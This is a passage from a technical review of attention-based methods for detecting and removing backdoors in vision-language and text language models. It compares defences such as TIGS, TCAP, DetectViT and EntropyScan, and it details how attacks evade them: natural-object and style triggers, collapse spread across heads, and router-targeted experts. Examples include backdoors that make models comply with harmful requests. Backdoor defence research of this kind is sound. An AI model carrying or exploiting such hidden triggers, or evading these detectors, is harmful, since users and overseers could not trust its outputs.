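Entropy had therefore separated the two groups well, but BYE removed the wrong one. If BYE had removed the higher-entropy group instead, its F1 would have been about 91%. For WaNet on the same model, the same change would have raised F1 from 8% to about 70%.

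Reversing the rule would not fix the other results. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and trigger, BYE's precision was between 3.5% and 11.2%, compared with 10% for a filter that picks samples at random. For most of these, entropy hardly separated the groups in either direction. The remaining case is Blend on InternVL2.5, where BYE removed no poisoned samples. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 96.9% to 89.5% after retraining, which suggests that BYE had removed clean samples.

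Blend does not always raise the entropy either. Liu and colleagues also used PhD, a set of yes-or-no questions that test whether a model reports things that are not in the picture. On InternVL2.5, BYE's filtering reduced Blend's success rate on this dataset from 85.3% to 14.4%, so the trigger had probably lowered the entropy of many poisoned samples. On LLaVA-NeXT, with the same trigger and dataset, the retrained model gave the attacker's sentence for every triggered image and got every clean question wrong.

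A detector for whole-image triggers therefore cannot assume in advance whether the trigger will raise or lower the share of attention on the system instructions. TCAP looks for an unusual minority of samples on either side of the normal share, but this assumes that the poisoned samples are the smaller group.

### Triggers in the user's text

Image entropy should be an unreliable measure when the trigger is in the question, because the image tokens are the same as in a clean sample. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does, its tokens cannot attend to the trigger. The first answer token can attend to both, so its attention to the image may still change, but the image contains nothing new for that attention to concentrate on.

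Allocation has a better chance of detecting text triggers, because the user's text is one of the three parts that TCAP measures. Liu and colleagues tried two such triggers. The first put "Hello!" in front of ScienceQA questions. The second, HiddenKiller, rewrote the questions in PhD into a rare sentence structure. The last two columns describe the model after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Model | F1 | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
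|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | InternVL2.5 | 100% | 0% | 96.8% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL | 100% | 0% | 97.2% |
| HiddenKiller | InternVL2.5 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 83.7% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 93.0% | 6.8% | 85.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL | 99.9% | 0% | 90.1% |

The trigger "Hello!" is an easy case because the same characters appear at the same place in every poisoned question. HiddenKiller is a harder test, and results vary widely between models. On InternVL2.5, almost a quarter of triggered questions still produced the attacker's sentence after filtering. Liu and colleagues call the reduction significant, but its size is unclear because they do not give the success rates before filtering.

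Part of the signal may come from the rewriting itself, because a longer question can lower the system share even without a backdoor. The paper doesn't run the rewritten questions through a clean model, which would show how much of the shift comes from the rewriting. The cause makes little difference to a company that only wants to remove the poisoned samples, but it matters more when honest customers write long or unusual questions, because a detector that reacts to sentence length would remove those too.

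Work on text-only models also suggests that measures of attention concentration are less effective when the trigger is a sentence structure. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PURE, a defence that tries to remove a backdoor by pruning heads whose attention concentrates abnormally. In a BERT sentiment classifier, PURE reduced the attack success rate to 17% when the trigger was an inserted word, but only to 35% for HiddenKiller, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger. Jin and colleagues explain that a sentence-level trigger spreads attention over many tokens instead of drawing it to one.

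*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokens of trigger sentences receive high attention. This can happen even when no single token stands out. If a head gives 8% of its weight to each of ten tokens in a trigger sentence, the sentence receives 80% of the attention. A detector could then find the trigger from the sentence's total share if it knew which tokens to add together. This method does not work against HiddenKiller, because the entire text has the trigger's structure, leaving no ordinary text for comparison.

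Similarity between heads seems to depend less on where the trigger sits. Jin and colleagues compared how the heads of a backdoored Llama 2 model distributed their attention over the prompt as the model wrote its answer, and reported the 99th percentile of similarity across head pairs. It rose from 0.915 on clean prompts to 0.992 on triggered ones when the trigger was an inserted word, and by about as much, from 0.885 to 0.972, with HiddenKiller.

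An experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* may help explain why some signals survive a change of trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with pairs of backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, Biblical or Shakespearean style, and sentence structures. For each trigger, they used 50 examples to measure the average change it caused in the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, then compared the directions of these changes.

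Iwahana and colleagues found that in the early layers, the similarity between activations for different triggers depended on the type of trigger. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type usually had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8. The model may recognise each trigger differently and then produce the attacker's output in much the same way. A detector that measures this later stage would depend less on the trigger's form, which fits TCAP's use of deep layers. However, these results are for activations, not attention, and Iwahana and colleagues note that similar outputs could account for some of the similarity.

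### A patch with the signal of a whole-image trigger

In DetectViT's main tests, similarity between heads revealed the patches, and entropy variance revealed the whole-image noise of BadVision. Huang and colleagues then ran the detector on five more attacks, with the same calibration images:

| Attack | What distinguishes it | Triggered images detected | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
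| BadEncoder | backdoor in an encoder trained without labels | 99.4% | 5.3% | 0.99 |
| DRUPE | the same, with training that hides the trigger's effect | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.99 |
| Low-Frequency | trigger in the picture's frequency components | 93.4% | 7.1% | 0.97 |
| Label-Consistent | poisoned samples keep their correct labels | 94.0% | 6.5% | 0.97 |
| Blended-Optimized | optimised pattern over the whole image | 99.1% | 0.6% | 1.00 |

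The first two attacks used a small vision transformer that was trained on tiny photographs and then classified traffic signs. The next two used a somewhat larger classifier with 200 classes, and the last used CLIP. Each of the five competing detectors did badly on at least one attack. DeDe and BackdoorIDS, which both examine the encoder's output, detected none of the Low-Frequency images.

Nearly all the detections of DRUPE came from the variance of entropy across heads, even though its trigger is a patch, which one would expect the heads to converge on, raising the similarity score. DRUPE trains the encoder to keep its representations of triggered images distributed like those of clean ones. Huang and colleagues believe that this suppresses the agreement between heads and makes their concentration vary more from head to head. They saw a similar trade-off when they penalised the similarity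 score in BadViT and BadCLIP.

The signal a trigger causes depends on the training method as well as the trigger's appearance. A defender who expected only patches and turned off the variance score to reduce false alarms would miss most DRUPE attacks.

Results for one whole-image trigger may not carry over to another. BadVision and Blended-Optimized use optimised patterns, which could affect attention more strongly than the fixed picture in ordinary Blend. Huang and colleagues did not test DetectViT on a fixed picture.

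Entropy variance might also help filters such as BYE, which average over heads and so can miss changes that differ from head to head. However, neither Rong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested it on the language-model layers that BYE uses.

### Objects, meanings and writing styles

Some triggers are ordinary features of an image or text, so a person would see nothing foreign in the input. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used everyday objects, such as a dog or a surfboard, as triggers. They scored how strongly each training picture showed the chosen object. If the score passed a threshold, they inserted a fixed phrase into the picture's caption without changing the pixels. The backdoored LLaVA models produced the phrase for 96% to 100% of new pictures containing the object, depending on the dataset.

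A measure of concentration is of little use here because a clean model describing a photograph of a dog also attends to the dog, so low entropy around the animal is normal. Allocation might not help much either, since the rest of the caption stays ordinary and the model still has to use the picture and the instructions. A simplified version of TCAP had trouble detecting TrojVLM, which also hides its phrase in a normal caption.

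Even successful detection could mislead, because every training picture that clearly shows the concept, such as a dog, is poisoned. A filter that only separated pictures with dogs from pictures without them would score very well, but it would also discard the dog pictures in a clean dataset.

The only evidence about which parts of an image influence the model is a Grad-CAM visualisation by Shen and colleagues. Grad-CAM uses gradients to map the regions that influence a chosen part of a network, and they applied it to the component that passes image tokens to LLaVA's language model. One token that had been neutral before the attack responded strongly to the dog afterwards. This suggests that the backdoor leaves some internal trace, but Grad-CAM does not show attention weights, and they did not test an attention-based detector.

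A training-set filter cannot detect their second attack, because no training sample contains the trigger. They removed every example whose answer contained "cat", then altered how the model represented related concepts during training. After training, the model tended to identify cats as dogs or other animals.

Meaning can also serve as a trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack that plants semantic triggers through poisoned data alone, without changing the image encoder or the training objective. In their review of attacks, Ge and colleagues mention one form of semantic trigger, a mismatch between picture and text, such as a question about a red car when the car in the picture is blue. Neither the car nor the word "red" is a trigger by itself, so attention has no trigger token to collapse onto. But the model has to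 compare the picture with the question, which could change how some heads divide their attention between them. Ge and colleagues also mention physical objects as triggers, but they tested their own detector on three other attacks.

Writing style is a similar problem in text. The attacker rewrites sentences in a chosen style, and the results need not share any words. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a complaint about an expensive vet becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". Text that a language model has continued can also be a trigger, since it differs from human writing in how predictable its words are. *CLIBE* detects models with such backdoors by changing their weights slightly and examining their outputs, without measuring attention. Jin and colleagues expect concentration to fail for style as it does for sentence structure. TCAP's results on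 HiddenKiller give some reason to think allocation could work for style, but Liu and colleagues did not test a style trigger.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT cannot defend against attacks that use natural but unfamiliar image features as triggers, and say other run-time detectors have the same weakness. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, because an attacker with a natural trigger can use the backdoor without altering the input.

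### Trigger types and measures

In the table, "tested" means that at least one experiment used that type of trigger, and "inferred" means that the entry is an expectation based on how the measure works. The allocation column refers to TCAP. The last two columns refer to DetectViT's scores in the image encoder, except where the table names Llama 2. The encoder does not receive the question, so a text trigger cannot affect it.

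| Trigger | Low image entropy | Attention allocation | Similarity between heads | Entropy variance across heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Tested: works on some models | Tested: works | Tested: usually works, but misses most of DRUPE | Tested: finds some patches and most of DRUPE |
| Whole-image pattern | Tested: unreliable, can remove the clean samples | Tested: works, with more misses on some triggers | Tested: fails on BadVision | Tested: works on BadVision |
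| Fixed word or greeting | Inferred: unreliable | Tested: works for "Hello!" | Tested in Llama 2: rises | Inferred: no signal |
| Sentence structure | Inferred: unreliable | Tested: works, but the backdoor partly survived on InternVL2.5 | Tested in Llama 2: rises | Inferred: no signal |
| Writing style | Inferred: unreliable | Inferred: may work | Inferred: may rise in a language model | Inferred: no signal |
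| Natural object | Inferred: fails when clean models also attend to the object | Inferred: weak if the rest of the answer stays normal | Inferred: fails | Inferred: fails |
| Mismatch between image and text | Inferred: fails | Inferred: may work | Inferred: no signal | Inferred: no signal |

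## Attention measures in text-only language models

A detector for a text-only model has to examine how attention is distributed across individual words, because there is no image within which attention could collapse. A trigger word draws extra attention in a backdoored model, but it hardly changes attention in most heads. Ordinary text also produces attention rows with nearly all their weight on one token.

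### Attention on trigger words in BERT

Lyu compared clean and backdoored BERT models that classify the sentiment of reviews. The measure was the average share of attention that a word receives from all the tokens in the text. The table gives this share, with its standard deviation, over all heads and over the 1% of heads with the highest values:

| Words | Clean model, all heads | Backdoored model, all heads | Clean model, top 1% | Backdoored model, top 1% |
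|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in clean text | 3.9% ± 2.1 | 4.0% ± 2.1 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Trigger words | 4.2% ± 3.8 | 12.5% ± 17.2 | 21.0% ± 3.7 | 89.0% ± 4.8 |
| Other words in triggered text | 4.0% ± 2.2 | 3.7% ± 2.2 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

In the backdoored model, a trigger word gets about three times as much attention as other words. The standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that a few heads attend strongly to the trigger and most attend to it little. The top 1% of heads, only one or two in a model of BERT's size, give the trigger 89% of their attention. (The top heads must differ between rows of the table, since a head that gives 89% to the trigger cannot also give 7.7% to each of the other words.) Some heads in the clean model give the trigger 21%, so a heavily attended word is not necessarily a trigger.

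Lyu also counted the heads in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token. On clean film reviews, a backdoored model had on average 47 such heads focused on separators (commas, full stops and the markers at the start and end of the text), seven on sentiment words and ten on other words. When a trigger was present, the focus moved to it in 14 of the 47 separator heads, five of the seven sentiment heads and seven of the ten heads focused on other words. Across four review datasets, heads of this kind gave the trigger between 19% and 76% of their attention on average, compared with at most 5% in clean models. Lyu later used this shift in a detector that searches a model for its trigger.

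The first table also allows a rough estimate of how much attention goes to the start and end markers instead of words. The top heads' 7.1% per word is what they would show if all their attention were divided among 14 words. If the texts were that long, the average head's 3.9% per word would add up to about 55%, leaving 45% for the markers.

### Attention sinks and harmless low entropy

Newer models direct even more of their attention to the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence token on a typical prompt.

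One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends mainly to the start marker. Suppose that such a head can attend to 100 tokens, gives 97% of its weight to the marker and spreads the rest evenly. The row's entropy is then 0.27 nats out of a possible 4.61, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.3 tokens. A row with 97% of its weight on a trigger word and the rest spread evenly would have the same entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't show that a head is attending to a trigger.

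The two rows have different effects on the residual stream. A head's output is an average of value vectors, weighted by attention. In the Gemma head, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends mostly to the marker. Entropy does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the attention weights.

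Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks to stop tokens from mixing too much information, which would eventually make their vectors alike. They changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through the other tokens when they removed the start marker. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink also contains global information that influences the output.

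Sinks vary in strength from head to head. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. A single entropy threshold for all heads would therefore flag some heads on ordinary prompts. Sinks usually fall on the first token but can occur anywhere in the text.

### Measuring collapse without the sinks

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, try to distinguish attention collapse from attention sinks. Their method, Tail-Risk Intrinsic Geometric Smoothing (TIGS), weakens backdoors while a model is in use, and its first stage detects suspicious attention rows. TIGS measures attention concentration and needs neither clean data nor a clean model.

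It begins by masking structural tokens. Special markers do not count as content, nor do tokens that are empty, blank or only punctuation. TIGS divides the remaining weights in each row by their sum and calculates the entropy *H* of the result. The row's collapse score is

$$s = \ln |C| - H$$

where |*C*| is the number of content tokens that the row covers. The score is the gap between the highest entropy the row could have and the entropy it does have. If attention covers 200 of 400 content tokens evenly, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it covers four of them, the score is ln 100, or 4.61.

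Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the start marker and spreads the other 10% evenly over half of the content tokens. The full row has low entropy, but its collapse score is only 0.69. However, the mask does not remove a sink that falls on an ordinary word, and it would hide a trigger made of punctuation. Renormalising has the same weakness here as with image tokens, because a head with 99.9% of its weight on the start marker and 0.1% on a single word gets the highest possible score.

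Each head's score is the average of its five highest row scores, because an average over all rows would hide a collapse that affects only a few. If five rows out of 300 score 5 and the others score 1, the average over all rows is 1.07, while the average of the top five is 5.

Finally, TIGS compares the heads within each layer. It subtracts the layer's average from the head's score *R* and divides by the standard deviation:

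$$Z = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

According to the published formula, a head counts as suspicious if either *R* or *Z* is above about 1.5. Within such heads, TIGS smooths the rows whose own score is above about 0.5. These thresholds are gradual, so the smoothing gets stronger as the scores rise past them.

Fan and colleagues report that only 0.5% to 0.8% of heads were active on clean prompts, far fewer than the rule for *Z* would flag if the scores in a layer were normally distributed. In that case, about 7% of heads would be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average on any prompt. The scores may follow a different distribution, or the software may apply a stricter rule than the formula.

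### Collapse when the attack succeeds

To find out whether collapse accompanies the trigger itself or the attacker's output, Fan and colleagues used BadChain, an attack that teaches a model false reasoning steps. They ran it on Llama-3-8B with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and report the medians for three groups of inputs:

| Input | Highest row score | Highest head score | Share of heads active |
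|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.14 | 1.48 | 0.5% |
| Triggered, attack failed | 2.85 | 1.95 | 1.2% |
| Triggered, attack succeeded | 8.52 | 7.34 | 8.4% |

The inputs on which the attack failed look much more like clean inputs than like successful attacks. This fits the idea that collapse is part of how the backdoor works and not just a reaction to odd text. But the failed group must be small, because a 98.4% success rate on the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set would leave at most about 21 failures.

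The paper also does not give the base of the logarithm used in its scores, and someone who copied the thresholds with the wrong base would get a different detector. A row score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of content tokens. With natural logarithms, a score of 8.52 would require about 5,000 content tokens, far more than a school mathematics problem contains. With base 2 it would require about 370, which is more plausible if the prompt includes worked examples.

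The gap between successful attacks and clean inputs was similar for three other attacks. Fan and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 between collapse and attack success. These correlations are hard to interpret because an ordinary rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.87.

The gap is wide enough that the highest score in a prompt might show whether it contains a trigger, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many triggered prompts this test would catch or how many clean ones it would flag. They report a false positive rate of 0.5% to 0.6% for rows in clean prompts of ordinary length. A 200-token prompt has 6,400 rows in a layer of 32 heads, so 0.5% is 32 rows per layer. That is tolerable for a method that only adjusts the rows it flags, but a filter that rejected every prompt with a flagged row would reject nearly all prompts.

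### Smoothing the flagged rows

TIGS smooths a row by multiplying the softmax's input scores by a factor below 1. For example, scores of 5, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. Halving the scores changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so the top token's weight shrinks but remains the largest. TIGS also moves some weight from the structural tokens to the content tokens. By default, it makes both changes only while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any text.

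Fan and colleagues tested four attacks with different kinds of trigger. BadEdit edits a model's parameters so that the word "mnemonics" activates the backdoor. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) responds to a scenario, such as a request to answer like a pirate. BadChain uses a writing style as its trigger, and EmbedX alters the input vectors of rare word pieces. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered GSM8K questions. The table gives the results with TIGS:

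| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | BadEdit | VPI | BadChain | EmbedX | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% → 80.5% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 10.5% | 14.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5% → 86.0% | 11.8% | 5.5% | 12.8% | 15.6% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 88.6% → 84.8% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 19.8% | 20.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 91.2% → 89.1% | 13.2% | 10.8% | 21.5% | 22.4% | not reported |
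| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 93.5% → 91.8% | 12.5% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 23.1% | not reported |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 85.1% → 81.6% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 11.5% | 15.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3-MoE-80B | 88.2% → 87.2% | 7.8% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.4% | not reported |

The two Llama models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. TIGS cut the success rates of attacks on them to between 4% and 16%, with little loss of accuracy. Some older defences do better on particular attacks. For example, W2SDefense reduced BadEdit's success rate to 5.2% on Llama-3-8B, but it requires retraining the model on 10,000 clean samples.

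Effects on open-ended answers are harder to judge. GPT-4 compared Llama-3-8B's answers with and without TIGS. On general instructions, it rated 83.5% of the pairs as ties, and it rated the TIGS answer worse in 12.0% and better in 4.5%. On prompts about safety, it rated 88.5% as ties and the TIGS answer worse in 8.5%.

The DeepSeek models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and TIGS protected them less well. When Fan and colleagues also smoothed attention during the first 32 generated tokens, BadChain's success rate on the 7B model fell from 19.8% to 12.5%. Accuracy on clean questions fell to 81.6%, and the delay rose to 18.4%. Smoothing throughout the answer reduced accuracy much more, to 75.4%. Smoothing only the generated tokens, and not the prompt, left the attack's success rate at 92.5%, so most of the trigger's influence apparently enters the residual stream while the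 model processes the prompt.

The two Qwen models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The ordinary attacks were about as easy to suppress in these models as in the dense ones, although another test of BadEdit on the 30B model gives a success rate after suppression of 11.5% instead of 5.4%. Fan and colleagues then designed an attack that makes the router send the trigger to a corrupted expert. TIGS reduced this attack's success rate only from 97.8% to 64.2%, because much of the backdoor lies outside the attention heads.

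### Long prompts and dispersed collapse

Removing the mask from TIGS raised BadChain's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 10.5% to 14.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 77.8%. Removing the average of the top five rows, which focuses TIGS on extreme rows, raised the success rate more, to 16.7%.

Long prompts are a bigger problem. With 32,000 tokens of context, the share of rows that TIGS wrongly smoothed rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. BadChain succeeded 18.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 71.2%, partly because the model itself is less accurate on such long texts. Fan and colleagues attribute the false positives to chance concentrations of attention on ordinary words. The formula may be another cause, because it can score the same attention pattern higher in a longer row. A head that always attends evenly to the nearest five words scores 3.0 in a row with 100 content tokens and 8.3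 in one with 20,000.

An attacker who controls training can also spread the collapse over many heads. Fan and colleagues did this by penalising the ratio between the highest and the average head score. With a moderate penalty, BadChain succeeded on 28.4% of triggered questions despite TIGS, and clean accuracy before any defence fell from 81.8% to 76.2%. A stronger penalty raised the success rate to 62.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.5%. Ordinary testing might reveal the damage from the stronger penalty, but the damage from the moderate one could go unnoticed if the user has no unpoisoned model for comparison.

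### Agreement between attention heads

Attention collapsing onto one word is a poor signal when the trigger is a sentence structure or a style. Jin and colleagues instead measure agreement between attention heads. Their measure, like DetectViT's similarity score, is based on the assumption that a trigger makes different heads attend to the same tokens.

The method compares heads by the attention that generated tokens give to the prompt, which forms one matrix per head. It joins the rows of each matrix into one vector and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, or about 524,000 pairs, and only the most similar 1% of them, about 5,200 pairs, exceed the 99th percentile of similarity. Unlike DetectViT's average, this percentile can rise when only about a tenth of the heads converge, because those heads form about 1% of the pairs.

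The experiment ran clean and triggered prompts through the same backdoored model, so it needed no clean model for comparison. The percentile rose for an inserted word and for HiddenKiller. It also rose from 0.930 to 0.995 for CBA, an attack that places pieces of its trigger in several parts of the prompt.

The values for clean prompts, between 0.885 and 0.930, are surprisingly low for a model with attention sinks. Two heads that each put 95% of their weight on the start marker have a similarity above 0.99, however they distribute the rest. If an eighth of the heads did this, more than 1% of all pairs would exceed 0.99 without any trigger. Llama 2's sinks may have been weak on these prompts, or the calculation may have left out the start marker. It would help to check both before applying the measure to another model, because strong sinks could hide the effect of a trigger.

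Jin and colleagues avoid treating every similar head as suspicious by also measuring how strongly each head affects the model's error. The safety score of head *h* is

$$S_h = 1 - \left[\alpha \max_{j \neq h} \cos(A_h, A_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_h}{G_{\max}}\right]$$

where *A* is a head's attention matrix, *G* is its influence on the error and α sets the balance between the two. With α at 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and 80% of the maximum influence scores 0.11. An equally similar head that rests on a sink and has 5% of the maximum influence scores 0.48. A threshold of 0.2 would mark only the influential head as suspicious.

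To repair the model, the method then trains the suspicious heads to distribute their attention more like the average safe head and fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean samples, changing the suspicious heads least. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral with eight attacks, whose triggers included inserted words, replaced words, sentence structures and text rewritten by another language model. The repair reduced the attacks' success rates from 76%–99.7% to 9%–30%, and performance on clean inputs fell by less than five percentage points.

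Most of the reduction in attack success came from aligning the heads. For an inserted word in a BERT sentiment classifier, alignment alone reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 18.4%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 53.4%. These results support the choice of heads, but they do not show how well similarity identifies triggered prompts. Jin and colleagues propose monitoring each incoming prompt for unusual similarity but report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

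### Combining attention with gradients

An allocation measure can work on single words instead of whole parts of a prompt. X-GRAAD, a detector from Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, adds up the attention that each token receives from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer. It then multiplies this by a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the token would affect the predicted class:

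$$\text{score}(k) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{a}_{ik} - 1\right) \cdot \frac{g_k}{\bar{g}}$$

Here *ā*ᵢₖ is the average weight that token *i* gives to token *k*, and *g*ₖ is the size of the gradient, divided by its average over the text. The 1 is the attention the average token receives, because *n* rows that each sum to 1 are divided among *n* tokens.

X-GRAAD needs the gradient because attention alone would often pick the wrong token. The estimate from Lyu's figures is that a triggered text has 16 tokens, with 12.5% of the attention on the trigger and about 20% on each of the start and end markers. The attention factor is then 1.0 for the trigger but more than 2 for each marker, so X-GRAAD works only if the prediction depends much more on the trigger than on the markers.

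X-GRAAD scores a text by its highest token score and flags the text if that score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores on clean samples. The defender therefore needs some clean text but no clean model. X-GRAAD then inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token and classifies the text again. If "cf" was the trigger, "cxf" should no longer activate the backdoor.

Das and colleagues tested the method on BERT and two smaller relatives, DistilBERT and ALBERT, against three attacks. Two of the attacks inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", and the third replaced ordinary words with chosen alternatives. HiddenKiller, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, would probably be much harder to stop by misspelling a word, because the structure would stay intact.

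## Testing a whole model on clean inputs

The attention signals described so far appear when the input contains a trigger. Someone who has downloaded a finished model has no triggered inputs, so an attention test can help only if the backdoor also changes the model's attention on clean inputs. It could, because the same weights process both kinds of input, and poisoned training rewards correct answers on clean samples without requiring the attention on them to stay the same. Two studies looked for this change, and their results seem to conflict. One found no reliable difference in BERT, while the other found a large difference in multimodal models.

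### Average entropy on clean text in BERT

The BERT experiment Lyu describes first appeared in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). The team had designed an attack that rewards randomly chosen heads in every layer for attending to the trigger during training, but only on poisoned samples. They wanted to know whether a defender without the trigger could still notice the attack.

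Average attention entropy on clean texts was similar for clean models, models with ordinary backdoors and models with the new attack. The paper calculated the entropy of every head in each model on 80 randomly chosen texts and averaged the results over all heads. It attributed some shifts in the values to the random choice of texts, and called entropy an "unreliable index" for finding backdoors. The share of attention on punctuation and on the start and end markers did not reveal the backdoored models either.

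This was a weak test, because a change in a few heads would hardly move the average. The BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads. If the entropy of every head in one layer fell by 0.3, the average over all 144 heads would fall by only 0.025. Differences in text length could easily hide a change that small, since the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens. If one set of 80 texts were 5% longer than another, its maximum entropy would be about 0.05 higher. Lyu and colleagues also compared the averages in plots and did not calculate a detection score. Their result shows that this average is a poor detector, but a backdoor could still change the entropy of individual heads or layers.

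### How EntropyScan works

EntropyScan, a method by Ge and colleagues, compares a suspect model with the official release of the same model. The defender needs 200 clean images and access to the internal values of both models. In the experiments, the images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

Both models process every image and write an answer. At each step, EntropyScan takes the latest token's attention row in the first layer of the language model. It keeps only the weights on the image tokens, renormalises them and calculates their Tsallis entropy with *q* = 2, which depends mostly on the largest weights. It then averages the entropy over heads and steps to get one value, *E*, for each image.

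The next step expresses the suspect's values in terms of how much the official model's values vary from image to image:

$$Z(x) = \frac{E_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad s(x) = |Z(x) - m|$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the official model's 200 values, and *m* is the median of that model's z-scores. If the official model has a mean of 0.980 and a standard deviation of 0.005, an image with an entropy of 0.970 in the suspect model has a z-score of −2. If *m* is zero, the image's anomaly score *s* is 2. An image with an entropy of 0.990 would get the same score, so EntropyScan, unlike BYE, does not depend on a backdoor lowering entropy.

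Finally, EntropyScan calculates the AUC between the suspect model's 200 anomaly scores and the official model's 200, and reports a backdoor if it is at least 0.8. If both sets of z-scores follow bell curves of equal width, the suspect's average z-score must differ from the official model's by about 1.7 standard deviations to reach that threshold.

Small but consistent shifts therefore go unnoticed. If the entropy of every image moved by half a standard deviation in the same direction, the AUC would be only about 0.54. Comparing the two models image by image would easily reveal such a shift, but it would probably also flag harmless fine-tuning more often.

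### Results on 192 models

Ge and colleagues trained 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones. Each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored one but no poisoned data. They backdoored LLaVA-1.5 with the ShadowCast and ImgTrojan attacks, and Otter, a smaller multimodal model, with VL-Trojan. They describe ShadowCast as using invisible changes to the whole image to cause false descriptions, and ImgTrojan as using particular images to make the model comply with harmful requests. VL-Trojan used triggers in both image and text, and its target output was a fixed sentence about a banana.

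The baseline in the table is Activation Clustering, an older method that Ge and colleagues adapted to compare the two models' internal representations of the image.

| Attack | Recall, Activation Clustering | Recall, EntropyScan | AUC, EntropyScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong labels | 9.4% | 87.5% | 0.852 |
| ShadowCast, misleading descriptions | 0% | 93.8% | 0.926 |
| ImgTrojan, hypothetical response | 93.8% | 100% | 0.987 |
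| ImgTrojan, AntiGPT | 84.4% | 100% | 0.998 |
| VL-Trojan, four image encoders | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |

Overall, Ge and colleagues report a recall of 0.973, an average AUC of 0.966 and no false alarms. Averaging the published rows gives slightly higher values, 0.977 for recall and 0.970 for AUC. The four VL-Trojan rows, merged here into one, make up half of each average. Activation Clustering also detected all of these models, so they were easy cases. Without them, EntropyScan's average AUC is 0.941.

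Finding no false alarms among 96 clean models is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a repository with 10,000 clean models would produce about 300 false alarms.

The column labelled F1 in the paper contains a different measure. It gives Activation Clustering an F1 of 0.500 on the attack where its recall is 0, although F1 must be 0 when a detector finds nothing. Every value in the column is halfway between the recall and 1, which is the accuracy on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models when there are no false alarms. The error hardly affects EntropyScan, whose true F1 would be about 0.986 instead of the reported 0.985, but it makes the baseline look much better than it was. The paper's text also reports an average recall of 0.9535 on ShadowCast, which is actually the average of the mislabelled column. The true recalls average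 0.907, so EntropyScan missed about 9% of the backdoored models instead of 5%.

Each AUC compares one suspect model with the official model, so an average of 0.966 does not mean that a backdoored model outscores a clean one 96.6% of the time. Calculating that probability would also require the clean models' AUCs, and Ge and colleagues report only that all of them were below 0.8.

Tsallis entropy had the best results of the three formulas they tried:

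| Formula | Average AUC | Accuracy (printed as F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, *q* = 2 | 0.966 | 98.4% |
| Rényi | 0.932 | 93.8% |
| Shannon | 0.931 | 91.4% |

Most of the benefit of Tsallis entropy came from ShadowCast, where the average AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.799 for Shannon entropy. The advantage was smaller in a separate test of different values of *q*. Raising *q* from 1 (Shannon entropy) to 2 increased the AUC from 0.856 to 0.879 on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.840 to 0.871 on a 13-billion-parameter one.

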